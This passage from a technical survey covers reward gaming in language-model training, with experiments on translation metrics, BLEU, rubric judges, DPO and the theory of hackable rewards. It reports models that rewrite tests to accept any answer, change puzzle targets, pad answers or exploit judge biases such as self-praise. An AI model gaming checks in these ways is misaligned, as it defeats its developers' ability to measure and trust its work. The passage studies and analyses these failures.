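Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that had been further trained on Wikipedia biographies. The table shows the results of three of their experiments, in percent.

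| Experiment | Feature | Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender only | Women | 50 | 7.4 | 36.7 |
| Four professions | Science | 40 | 1.5 | 20.1 |
| | Art | 40 | 10.9 | 31.6 |
| | Business | 10 | 10.9 | 10.2 |
| | Sports | 10 | 19.5 | 11.9 |
| Gender and science | Women | 50 | 7.4 | 28.8 |
| | Science | 100 | 1.2 | 74.7 |

Every share moved in the right direction, and the method handled a mixture of constraints in one run, but the shares that had to rise a long way all fell short. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the general shortfall to how difficult it is to train a generator to match the target. The fitting step may also have contributed, because they stopped it once the squared error was below 0.01. With a single constraint, that tolerance allows a target share as low as about 40% women.

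They also compared the methods in 17 experiments with pointwise constraints, where ordinary reward training is possible. One experiment required text that a classifier would judge "very positive". Plain policy gradients produced phrases such as "performance performance performance". A KL-penalised model wrote fluent sentences, but 4,418 of 10,000 samples were "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" and 3,560 began with another stock sentence. The examples printed for distributional control occurred once each.

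The collapse of the KL-penalised model is surprising because the penalty is supposed to preserve variety. Either the penalty was too weak for that reward or training did not reach the optimum, and each problem needs a different fix.

### Translations and summaries

*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to tasks such as translation, where each input needs its own target distribution. The target for input $x$ is proportional to $P_x(y)=\pi_0(y\mid x)\,b(x,y)$, where $b$ is 1 if the output $y$ passes a check and 0 if it fails. The normalising constant varies between inputs, so the method estimates it for each one from a batch of outputs. Without these separate estimates, inputs for which few outputs pass would get the wrong weight.

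The translation test used a small model, T5, to translate English sentences containing number words into French. A translation passed if it had a digit for each number word, such as "2" instead of "deux" for "two". The starting model passed 0.6% of the time. The new method raised this to about 70% with almost no loss in BLEU.

A model trained with plain policy gradients also satisfied the check, but it did so by appending all the digits to the end of each translation, and BLEU collapsed. This is reward gaming of a rule that the developers wrote themselves. A model trained with a KL penalty stayed so close to its starting model that it hardly improved.

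Distributional control avoided the trick because its target preserves the starting model's relative probabilities among outputs that pass. Suppose the starting model gives a proper translation with "2" a probability of 0.005 and one with stray digits at the end a probability of 0.000001. Both pass, so the proper translation remains 5,000 times as likely. The optimum of a KL-penalised reward also preserves this ratio if both outputs get the same score. With a learned reward, the ratio usually changes because gamed text scores higher than good text, and the exponential in the optimum magnifies the difference.

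*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) suggests that the trailing digits were not inevitable even under plain reward training. With a right-or-wrong reward, an idealised update multiplies the probability of all outputs with the same reward by the same factor, so their proportions should not change. In practice, chance variation in the samples and the generalisation of a simple trick across inputs probably change these proportions. The target in reward training moves with the current model, whereas distributional control keeps a fixed target, so later updates can correct such drift.

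For summaries, the check required at least four names of people, places or similar entities, all of them present in the source. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues found that the summaries then contained more correct names and matched the reference summaries better, although training had not used the references. The minimum of four mattered because a rule against invented names alone would have accepted a summary with no names, much as the AgreeSum classifier accepted summaries of two tokens. Training with plain policy gradients produced summaries full of names, many of them irrelevant or invented.

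These experiments covered only pointwise checks. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues left constraints on averages for translation and summarisation to future work.

### Which kind of closeness

KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of its arguments affects what a generator learns. Distributional control minimises the forward KL from the target $p$ to the generator $\pi_\theta$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is large when the generator gives very low probability to text that is likely under the target. KL-penalised reward training minimises the reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,p)$, which is large when the generator often produces text that is very unlikely under the target.

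*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (Go, Korbak and colleagues, 2023) introduced f-DPG, which works with a family of divergences. Each divergence converts the ratio $p/\pi_\theta$ into a different reward. The table shows these rewards for a text the generator produces far too rarely and one it produces far too often. Constants are set so that a text with the right probability gets zero.

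| Divergence | Reward at $p/\pi_\theta=100$ | Reward at $p/\pi_\theta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 99 | −0.99 |
| Reverse KL | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 3.9 | −0.68 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Forward KL can make training erratic because a few rare samples can dominate an update. The reverse KL penalty for text that is unlikely under the target can grow without limit, so the generator tends to produce only a few safe outputs. If the target gives zero probability to text the generator can produce, reverse KL is infinite and developers can't use it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence lies between the two and avoids the most extreme values.

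Go and colleagues compared these divergences on 13 tasks. Reverse KL usually satisfied the preference best and produced the least varied text, while forward KL did the opposite. Jensen-Shannon was a good compromise throughout. Surprisingly, when the task was to include a particular word, training with forward KL left the model further from the target than the alternatives did, even as measured by forward KL. The differences persisted as model size rose from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

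One task concerned the attitude a text expresses towards a religious group. A classifier gave GPT-2's sentences about Muslims an average score of 0.385, compared with 0.568 for Christians. Training towards equal averages raised the ratio between them from 0.68 to 0.80. But the same classifier defined the constraint and measured the result, so the improvement may partly reflect its errors. Most of the sentiment results have the same weakness. They show how well each method reaches a target, but not whether the target is good.

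More recent work applies these ideas to larger models and reasoning tasks. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) defines an explicit target for reasoning and uses a parameter $\alpha$ to move between the two kinds of KL. At $\alpha=0$ it recovers the forward KL, which preserves more of the original variety but loses some precision. *SetPO* (2026) treats variety as a property of the whole distribution and calculates how a small increase in one output's probability would change that variety. An output gains credit for being unlike the others and loses credit for making similar outputs less novel. Like the weights $\lambda$, this turns a requirement on the set into a score for each output, but here the score changes with the set.

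### When the starting model is a bad guide

All these methods inherit the starting model's faults. Pang and colleagues note that models trained by imitation may give high probability to unreasonably short translations and to repetitive text. The penalty does not discourage such text unless it becomes more common. In the worked example with $\beta=0.1$, gamed text made up 5% of the optimal generator's output when it made up 0.1% of the starting model's, but it would make up 74% if it started at 5%. This may partly explain why translations of long sentences stayed repetitive in the BLEURT experiment even under stronger penalties.

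Keeping the generator close to its starting model also holds back good text. If the gamed text in the example were instead an excellent translation that the starting model produces once in a thousand attempts, with the same reward of 1.0, its share at $\beta=0.1$ would again be only 5%. This is because the penalty depends on how unlikely the text is under the starting model, regardless of whether it is good.

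How much this matters depends on the task. A translation model trained on millions of human translations probably has little to discover. Pang and colleagues are more concerned about tasks such as AgreeSum, where reference summaries are scarce and the imitation model is therefore weak. They give stories, style transfer and code as further examples of tasks where judging a text is often easier than writing one. In these cases, developers use reward training precisely to find outputs that the starting model would seldom produce.

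Choosing how strongly to restrain the generator is also hard. Developers can't do it by maximizing the proxy reward, which is highest when there is no restraint. Pang and colleagues conclude that developers may need a second automatic evaluator for tuning, which brings back the original problem of finding a reliable one. The explicit penalty may also offer little benefit over stopping training early, as *Conditioning Predictive Models* observes.

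Another drawback of distributional control is that somebody has to name each property and write a program that measures it. In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, nobody had thought of ellipses beforehand, although it would have been easy to limit the share of translations containing one and to set that limit from the reference translations. In another run, the problem was the word "conduct" instead.

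The measurement can also be a crude proxy. In the gender task of Go and colleagues, a text counted as female if it had more female than male pronouns. A generator could meet the target by changing the pronouns in biographies of men. Keeping the generator close to its starting model makes this less likely, since that model presumably rarely produced such biographies, but the pronoun count doesn't exclude them.

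Rare properties are hard to control even when they are easy to measure. In one of the word tests, the starting model produced "Wikileaks" in about 8 of every million texts. A developer who wanted a fixed share of texts to contain the word would need more than 100,000 samples to expect a single example, and the weight can't be fitted without examples.

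## Replacing part of the learned reward with checks, principles or fixed data

Distributional control relies on programs that measure properties of a text. Developers can also put the results of such programs directly into the reward, which is the idea behind a fourth group of remedies. For example, a reward model has to infer from ratings that a translation into Chinese should be in Chinese. The ratings contain little evidence of this because raters hardly ever see output in Korean, but a language identifier can check the language directly. If checks cover every property they can, the learned score only has to cover the rest, and the generator has fewer errors to exploit.

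Checks can fail too. The French translator that put all its digits at the end of the sentence satisfied its developers' rule. The approach therefore depends on choosing checks that a generator can't easily satisfy with poor output.

### Closing the gaps in a translation metric

*Mending the Holes* describes WALAR, a method that a Carnegie Mellon University team developed for languages with few reference translations. It trains on source sentences alone, so its reward must come from quality estimation. The team used a version of MetricX-24 that scores translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). They found that both this metric and xCOMET, a newer relative of COMET, gave high scores to outputs that no reader would accept. The table shows four outputs for an English sentence about gymnastics safety that the model should have translated into Chinese.

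| Output | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese translation, written out twice | −2.91 | 89.97 |
| Korean translation | −2.36 | 97.90 |
| English paraphrase | −3.08 | 99.19 |
| Chinese translation with an invented clause | −2.05 | 81.06 |

The minus sign before 99.19 in the paper is presumably a slip, because xCOMET runs from 0 to 100. The paper gives no score for a correct translation of this sentence, so the table doesn't show whether the metrics would rank these outputs above a good one. But the MQM scale that MetricX imitates deducts five points for a single major error, and all four outputs lost less than that. In another example, the model should have translated a French sentence into German. A French paraphrase scored −0.37 and an Italian translation −0.35, so each lost less than the penalty for one minor error.

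This version of MetricX can reward a copy of the source because it receives the source and the output but no indication of the target language, and a copy has exactly the right meaning. MetricX-25 does receive the language, which might help. MetricX and xCOMET can also work with or without a reference, and any reference becomes part of the same input. If the output contains the translation twice, the metric can mistake the second copy for a reference that agrees perfectly with the first. A model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to do this in every output, but the larger models did not.

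WALAR adds two checks to the MetricX score $q$. If the output is in the wrong language, it gets the lowest possible MetricX score. Otherwise its reward also depends on $F$, which measures how well the words of the source and the translation match:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}-25 & \text{if the language is wrong}\\ q(x,y)+20\,F(x,y') & \text{if it is right}\end{cases}$$

To compute $F$, an embedding model turns every word into a vector, and the method pairs source and target words whose vectors are similar in both directions. With $A$ pairs, $m$ source words and $n$ words in the translation,

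$$P=\frac{A}{n}\qquad R=\frac{A}{m}\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a ten-word source has nine matches in a ten-word translation. Then $F=0.9$, which adds 18 points to the reward. If the translator pads the sentence to 20 words without adding a match, $P$ falls to 0.45, $F$ falls to 0.6, and the reward drops by six points. Leaving words out lowers $R$ in the same way.

The word check led the models to mix languages within a sentence, because a source word copied into the translation matches itself very well. The language identifier often missed this because most of the sentence was still in the right language. The team added a tool that finds and masks foreign segments before the method computes $F$. The formula uses this masked translation, $y'$, so copied words no longer add to the reward.

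The team then trained LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual model with 8 billion parameters, using different parts of the reward. In the table below, spBLEU is BLEU computed on word pieces from a shared multilingual vocabulary, and any output in the wrong language receives an xCOMET score of zero. Both scores are for translation from seven test languages.

| | Before training | MetricX only | MetricX and language check | Full reward |
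|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 7.67% | 92.43% | 3.96% | 4.44% |
| Average length in tokens | 83.0 | 40.0 | 79.1 | 65.2 |
| spBLEU | 15.73 | 1.47 | 12.38 | 18.11 |
| xCOMET | 65.73 | 0.01 | 70.84 | 70.25 |

Training with MetricX as the only reward made the translator nearly useless. The language check corrected the output language, but spBLEU remained below its starting value, which the team attributes to added content. xCOMET rose at the same time, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the problem. With the word check, the average length came close to the reference translations' 62 tokens, and spBLEU rose above its starting value.

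Native speakers also preferred translations from the WALAR version to those from the original model. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they chose WALAR's 42% of the time and the original's about 24% of the time. For English to Kannada, they chose WALAR's 51% of the time and the original's about 10%. This is good evidence that the checks improved the translations and not just the scores, but it covers only two language directions, compared with 1,414 in the automatic tests. The gains were smaller for other models. Average spBLEU rose by 2.2 points for LLaMAX3-8B but only 0.5 for Qwen3-8B.

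The word check needed careful weighting. As its weight rose from 0 to 20, spBLEU on validation data rose from 12.9 to 19.7, but at a weight of 25 the score fell to 16.7. The team chose the weight using spBLEU, which requires references, so a developer without references would need another way to set the weight.

Both checks rely on learned models, a language identifier and an embedding model, so a generator may still exploit their errors. But they measure narrower properties than overall translation quality, and their results are easier to verify. The formula as printed counts pairs rather than words, so if a translation appears twice, each source word could match both copies and $F$ could even rise. The larger models didn't repeat themselves in these experiments, but it isn't clear that the word check was the reason.

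### Word overlap as a reward

When references are available, BLEU is an easy check to add. *Translation with Thought* describes a translator that reasons before it answers. Its quality reward is the sum of BLEU and COMET. An output in the wrong format gets −2 instead, and a separate penalty discourages repeated sequences of 20 tokens in the reasoning.

Suppose a vague paraphrase gets 0.85 from COMET and 0.10 from BLEU, while a faithful translation gets 0.83 and 0.35. COMET alone slightly favours the paraphrase, but the sum favours the faithful translation by 0.23. The paper reports that BLEU fell rapidly when a COMET-type metric was the only reward, and that both scores rose together under the combined reward. However, the caption for its training curves says quality improved under every reward, so the decline may be less clear than the text suggests. The combined reward would also penalise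 a free but accurate translation. RIVAL's second output, which predicts BLEU, has the same drawback.

The combined reward scored only the translation, and when the generator was not first trained on examples, its reasoning became nearly useless. Three stock sentences, such as "I will translate this Chinese sentence into English", made up about 73% of the reasoning for Chinese-English translation. The translations did not obviously suffer, but the result shows that a generator may preserve very little of what the reward does not score.

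*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU as the whole reward for following general instructions. With five reference answers from strong language models, BLEU agreed with people's choices between two chatbot answers 74.2% of the time, even though good answers to the same question can have few words in common. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%, and always choosing the longer answer reached 65.1%. BLEU needed good references, and agreement was only 60.9% with a single reference from a model of 0.5 billion parameters.

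BLEU has no representation of meaning, but it can succeed because word overlap with a reference can reward a correct fact or the right format. In one example, a user asked for the world population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. The better answer shared the figure of 6.1 billion with the reference, while the worse one gave several wrong figures. BLEU did poorly on mathematics, where the same result can take many forms.

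Chang and colleagues then trained three models on the 5,000 instructions for which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. The table shows the average results on four benchmarks, as judged by a language model.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
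| BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |

BLEU came fairly close to the reward model, and the results with random rewards rule out the possibility that any reward would have helped. Two annotators also compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models and judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. The annotators were co-authors but had not seen any outputs before.

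These results don't show that BLEU resists gaming under stronger optimisation, because training went through the 5,000 instructions only once, four at a time, for about 1,250 updates. Earlier attempts to train on BLEU often produced worse text, and Chang and colleagues credit their better results to stronger starting models, better references and better algorithms. The method also still relies on learned judgments of what makes a good answer. These have partly moved from the reward model into the references, since language models wrote about half of the references in the main experiments.

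### Written principles and rubrics

Many qualities people want in a text, such as tact or good advice, have neither a simple check nor a reference, but developers can still write down what they want. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) does this with a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful response. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a language model compares pairs of answers according to a principle, and these comparisons replace human judgments of harmlessness in training a reward model.

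Developers can read and correct the principles, which they can't do with preferences implicit in thousands of ratings. But the generator still trains on a learned score. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues found that with too much training, their assistant became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most replies to harmful requests. They responded partly by rewriting some of the principles.

A rubric lists criteria specific to each prompt. An LLM judge decides which ones an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. For a question about a child's fever, a rubric might give five points for the right dose, three for the warning signs and two for clear organisation. An answer with the right dose and clear organisation but no warning signs would get a reward of 0.7.

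Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues distinguished two ways a rubric-based reward can go wrong in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The judge may credit a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), and had three frontier models check the judges' verdicts.

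They looked at the criteria the judge had just begun to credit and measured the share that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, without an upward trend. Both judges made similar mistakes, often accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion or crediting a claim that the answer only implied.

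Using a stronger judge did not fix the problems with the rubrics. After a model had medical training with that judge, the three frontier models preferred its answers for 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers for 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

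Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this happened because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on accuracy or on leaving something out. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. They present the link as a correlation. The evidence is also limited because all the evaluators were language models, and people might have minded the longer answers less.

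Randomly changing the rubric makes it somewhat harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) first measured this exploitation with two judges, a weaker one for training and a stronger one for evaluation. With ordinary rubric training on medical questions, the evaluation judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. A training judge that was always too generous would not explain this, because the two scores would then rise and fall together.

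Their remedy hides about 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies only "well organised" earns nothing when that criterion is hidden. If three criteria all cover good organisation, hiding each one independently with probability 0.5 hides all three only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested a version that hides similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

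On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with ordinary training and 16.4 points when about half the criteria were hidden. Peak scores hardly changed, so hiding criteria mainly slows the decline. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing defective rubrics before training, which could complement hiding criteria but would not correct the judge's own errors.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied those errors by introducing them deliberately. The experiment, which Gupta and Joshi reviewed, tested four biases on each of two data sets, and models learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight settings. In one setting, the judge had a strong bias towards answers that praised themselves and gave them a bonus. Training on health questions with this judge lowered a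 model's score on a medical benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training with the same rubric but no bonus raised it to 47.4.

### Learning from fixed data

All these rewards score text that the generator has just written, so it can learn to produce text that they score too highly. Another option is to train only on existing texts.

Two of the people behind *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Richard Yuanzhe Pang and He He, had earlier proposed such a method in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021). Their method, GOLD, learns from reference texts but weights each word. In simplified form, the update for a reference $y$ is

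$$\sum_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)\;Q_t\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Ordinary imitation gives every word the same weight. GOLD multiplies the weight by the generator's current probability for the word and by $Q_t$, an estimate of the reward from that point on. If $Q_t$ is equal for two words and the generator gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.01, the first counts 60 times as much. The generator therefore learns mostly from the kinds of reference text it can already produce well and very little from unusual ones, which makes its output somewhat less varied. Pang and He reported better results than imitation or ordinary policy gradients in summarisation, question generation and translation. Ellipses could not have spread under GOLD as they did in the Chinese-English experiment, because GOLD never rewards the generator for its own translations. For the same reason,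 the generator can't learn from a good translation that is missing from the references.

GOLD learns only from good examples. The cringe loss, which Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *The CRINGE Loss*, also uses bad ones. For each word in a bad text, the method samples an alternative from the words the model currently considers most likely. If $s^-$ is the model's score for the bad word and $s^+$ its score for the alternative, the loss is

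$$-\log\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s^-}}$$

The method lowers the score of a word that annotators marked as bad, relative to a plausible replacement. If they had marked a stray ellipsis, for example, training would make the model more likely to write an ordinary word in its place. Training can also continue in rounds, with a classifier labeling the model's new outputs as good or bad. This corrects more of the model's own mistakes, but it brings back a learned judge whose errors the model can exploit.

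Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), is the best-known method of this kind. It uses pairs of outputs in which people preferred one to the other, and it needs no separate reward model. The optimum under a KL penalty satisfies $r=\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_0)+\beta\log Z(x)$, so a generator's own probabilities can stand in for the reward. Substituting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels $Z(x)$, which is the same for both outputs:

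$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and instead adjusts the generator to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) still found over-optimisation in DPO and two related methods when they trained summarisation models. Quality often began to decline before training had gone through the preference data once.

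The formula suggests one reason. Suppose the preferred summary becomes 10 times as likely as it was under the starting model and the rejected one a tenth as likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the predicted probability of the human choice is about 0.61. It is also 0.61 if the preferred summary becomes 1/100 as likely and the rejected one 1/10,000 as likely. In the second case, the lost probability goes to other summaries, which nobody has rated. Training on fixed data avoids optimizing new text against a reward, but it doesn't determine what the generator will write.

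Imitating selected outputs is a more cautious way to use fixed data. A variant of WALAR sampled 32 translations per sentence from LLaMAX3-8B, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to imitate it. This achieved about 70% of reinforcement learning's gain in spBLEU but only 36% of its gain in xCOMET. Reinforcement learning may have found better translations that spBLEU scores too low. It may also have raised the learned scores without improving the translations as much, since MetricX was part of the reward and xCOMET has similar flaws.

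### Open-ended writing

This approach is hard to apply to stories. A program can check a story's length, language and format, or whether it includes a required character, but a dull story can pass all of these checks.

BLEU did better than this suggests on a benchmark's creative tasks, where the 7-billion-parameter model trained on it scored 66.7, compared with 67.2 for the one trained on a reward model and 60.4 for imitation. But overlap with one reference story can hardly measure originality. Chang and colleagues observed that the starting model often failed to follow instructions, so BLEU may have helped mainly by teaching it to produce the kind of text requested. A language model judged the creative tasks, so readers might not see the same improvement.

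Rubrics are more flexible, but the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found would probably be worse for fiction. A rubric can reward vivid images and a surprising ending, and a generator can supply both in every story. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, ordinary rubric training also made answers more uniform and template-like late in the run. Such uniformity may be tolerable in medical advice, but it defeats much of the purpose of creative writing.

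Wang, Hao and colleagues measured how rubric training on instructions and health questions affected writing. The starting model scored 4.5 on a writing benchmark. It scored 4.4 or 4.1 after training without a planted bias, and 3.9 or 3.3 after training with the self-praise bonus. Because they didn't train on writing, the results are little evidence of how well a rubric made for stories would work. For now, checks can rule out some bad stories, such as empty or repetitive ones, but choosing among the rest still depends on human readers or on a model that imitates them.

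## Limiting optimisation because no proxy is fully safe

Any model that imitates human readers will misjudge some texts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats reward gaming as solvable in principle by improving the reward model, but calls doubt about whether this works in practice possibly the greatest weakness of the whole approach. Some more sceptical researchers expect a gap between proxy and true reward to remain whatever developers do, so they would limit how strongly training optimises the proxy and prepare for it to fail.

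Wang and colleagues give a general reason to expect such a gap, which they call the proxy compression hypothesis. The quality of a text depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, and a reward model compresses them into one number. A valid proof and a fabricated one may then get the same score, and training may favour whichever is easier to produce. The problem comes from losing features that affect quality. Compression alone doesn't explain it, because the true reward in their theory is also a single number.

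### When two rewards conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put the sceptical case mathematically. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J_2(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

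$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

The proxy and true reward functions are unhackable on a set of policies if no switch from one policy $\pi'$ in the set to another policy $\pi$ would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one.

Two kinds of unhackable pair are of little use. A constant reward function gives every policy the same value, so it can't conflict with anything. Equivalent reward functions put all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved that for the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose each action with any probability, no other unhackable pairs exist. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem also allows equivalence.)

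Suppose a generator can write only three translations of a sentence.

| Translation | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 10 | 10 |
| Clumsy | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The proxy ranks the translations correctly, and its only error is scoring the clumsy one a point too low. A generator that always writes the clumsy translation has a true reward of 6 and a proxy reward of 5. Another generator writes the accurate translation 55% of the time and the wrong one 45% of the time, so it averages 5.5 on both rewards. Replacing the first generator with the second raises the proxy reward by half a point but lowers the true reward by half a point.

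The proof relies on average reward being linear in the probabilities. Every possible generator in the example is a point in a triangle with the three translations at its corners. Generators with the same true reward lie on a straight line, and all such lines are parallel. The same holds for the proxy. If the two sets of lines run in different directions, a small step from any point inside the triangle can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one. This is impossible only if the lines coincide and both rewards rise in the same direction, which makes the two rewards equivalent.

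For tasks with many steps, Skalse and colleagues replace the probabilities with visit counts. $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the average number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in situation $s$, with later steps counting for less. The average reward is still linear:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not avoid the problem, because the argument holds as long as the probabilities can vary freely within some small region.

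### What the theorem leaves open

The result changes if the set of policies is finite. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that earns one point for each of three rooms it cleans. It has eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. A proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable, even though it isn't equivalent to the true reward. A proxy that also ignores the bedroom is hackable, because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen.

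Skalse and colleagues also proved that every finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts allows a useful unhackable pair. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this slightly by requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line. For instance, if there are only two policies and their true values differ, any non-constant proxy either ranks them correctly, which makes it equivalent to the true reward, or reverses them, which makes it hackable.

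A developer who chooses among a few saved versions of a translator has a finite set of policies. Training can reach many more, but perhaps not enough for the theorem to apply. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it can't vary the probability of every text independently. The theorem doesn't cover infinite sets restricted in this way, and Skalse and colleagues show that only some of them allow useful unhackable pairs.

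The theorem also does not establish how large the loss is. In the translation example, no change that raises the proxy reward can lower the true reward by a full point, because the proxy never overrates a translation and never underrates one by more than a point. More generally, if a proxy is never wrong by more than $\delta$, any loss of true reward from raising it is less than $2\delta$. Maximising the proxy in the example even produces the accurate translation every time, which is the best outcome. A hackable proxy can therefore be safe to maximise. But learned metrics have no such guaranteed limit on their errors, as MetricX-24's trouble with empty translations showed.

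*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls Skalse and colleagues' definition of unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition of reward hacking should include a threshold for the true reward. Skalse and colleagues also call their definition arguably too strict, and suggest counting only conflicts in which the true reward changes by more than some amount. They acknowledge that a hackable proxy does not necessarily lead to hacking, but they consider learned rewards almost certainly hackable and recommend using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

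This recommendation seems reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the theorem alone. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, while the case for caution depends on how often training causes serious damage in practice.

### More capable models

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for four simulated tasks and, for each, trained neural networks whose sizes differed by factors of 100 to 10,000.

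In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which kept the many cars on the highway moving fast but left the passengers in that car stuck.

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases, behavior changed suddenly once the networks passed a certain size, so the change was hard to predict from smaller networks. Gaming happened even though the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most of the tasks. But when the proxy in an Atari game rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, larger networks also scored more points, which was the true goal.

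These agents were small and did not write text, but *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from language models. In its arithmetic puzzle, the model must combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make a target such as 57. The model returns one file with its answer and another with the test that checks it. The proxy reward depends on whether the test passes, and the true reward on whether the arithmetic is correct. A model can game the task by rewriting the test to accept anything, or by changing the target to a number it can reach.

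Only two of eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters learned to game the task when the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly. The researchers then added a stage before reinforcement learning in which models imitated about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which gamed the test. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B gamed the test in 96.3% of its final answers, while two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%.

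That fits the earlier finding about capability, but other results complicate it. Llama-3.1-8B hardly gamed the task, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama reached a gaming rate of about 80% when gamed solutions made up at least 5% of the examples it had imitated. One of the two models that discovered gaming without any examples also had only 3 billion parameters. Within this range, earlier training data seem to matter at least as much as size. Much larger models also cheat. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues cite a benchmark that models can pass only by cheating, and frontier models did so in up to 76% of cases.

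### Defences proposed in 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists several ways to make rewards harder to exploit. Its examples are robots and game-playing agents, but four of its ideas also apply to text generation.

One remedy is to combine multiple rewards by taking their average, minimum or a quantile. For translation, the scores could come from a learned metric, a word-matching check and an LLM judge, all converted to the same scale. If the minimum is used, one mistakenly low score is enough to give a good translation a low reward. Using the second-lowest of five scores tolerates one such mistake, but a bad translation then needs only four mistakenly high scores to get a high reward. Scores of different kinds probably share fewer errors than the similar reward models whose ensembles continued to reward lists and long summaries. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that some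 bad behaviour may still do well on every score.

Capping the reward works much like the reshaping described earlier. Developers could set the cap at the typical score of a good human translation, but they would need to cap the total rather than the score per sentence. If each sentence could earn at most one point, a generator could still collect 30 points by writing 30 sentences. A cap also doesn't help when an easy trick earns a high score within the normal range. In the 2016 example, a robot closes its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. The two-word summaries that counted as faithful are a close equivalent in text.

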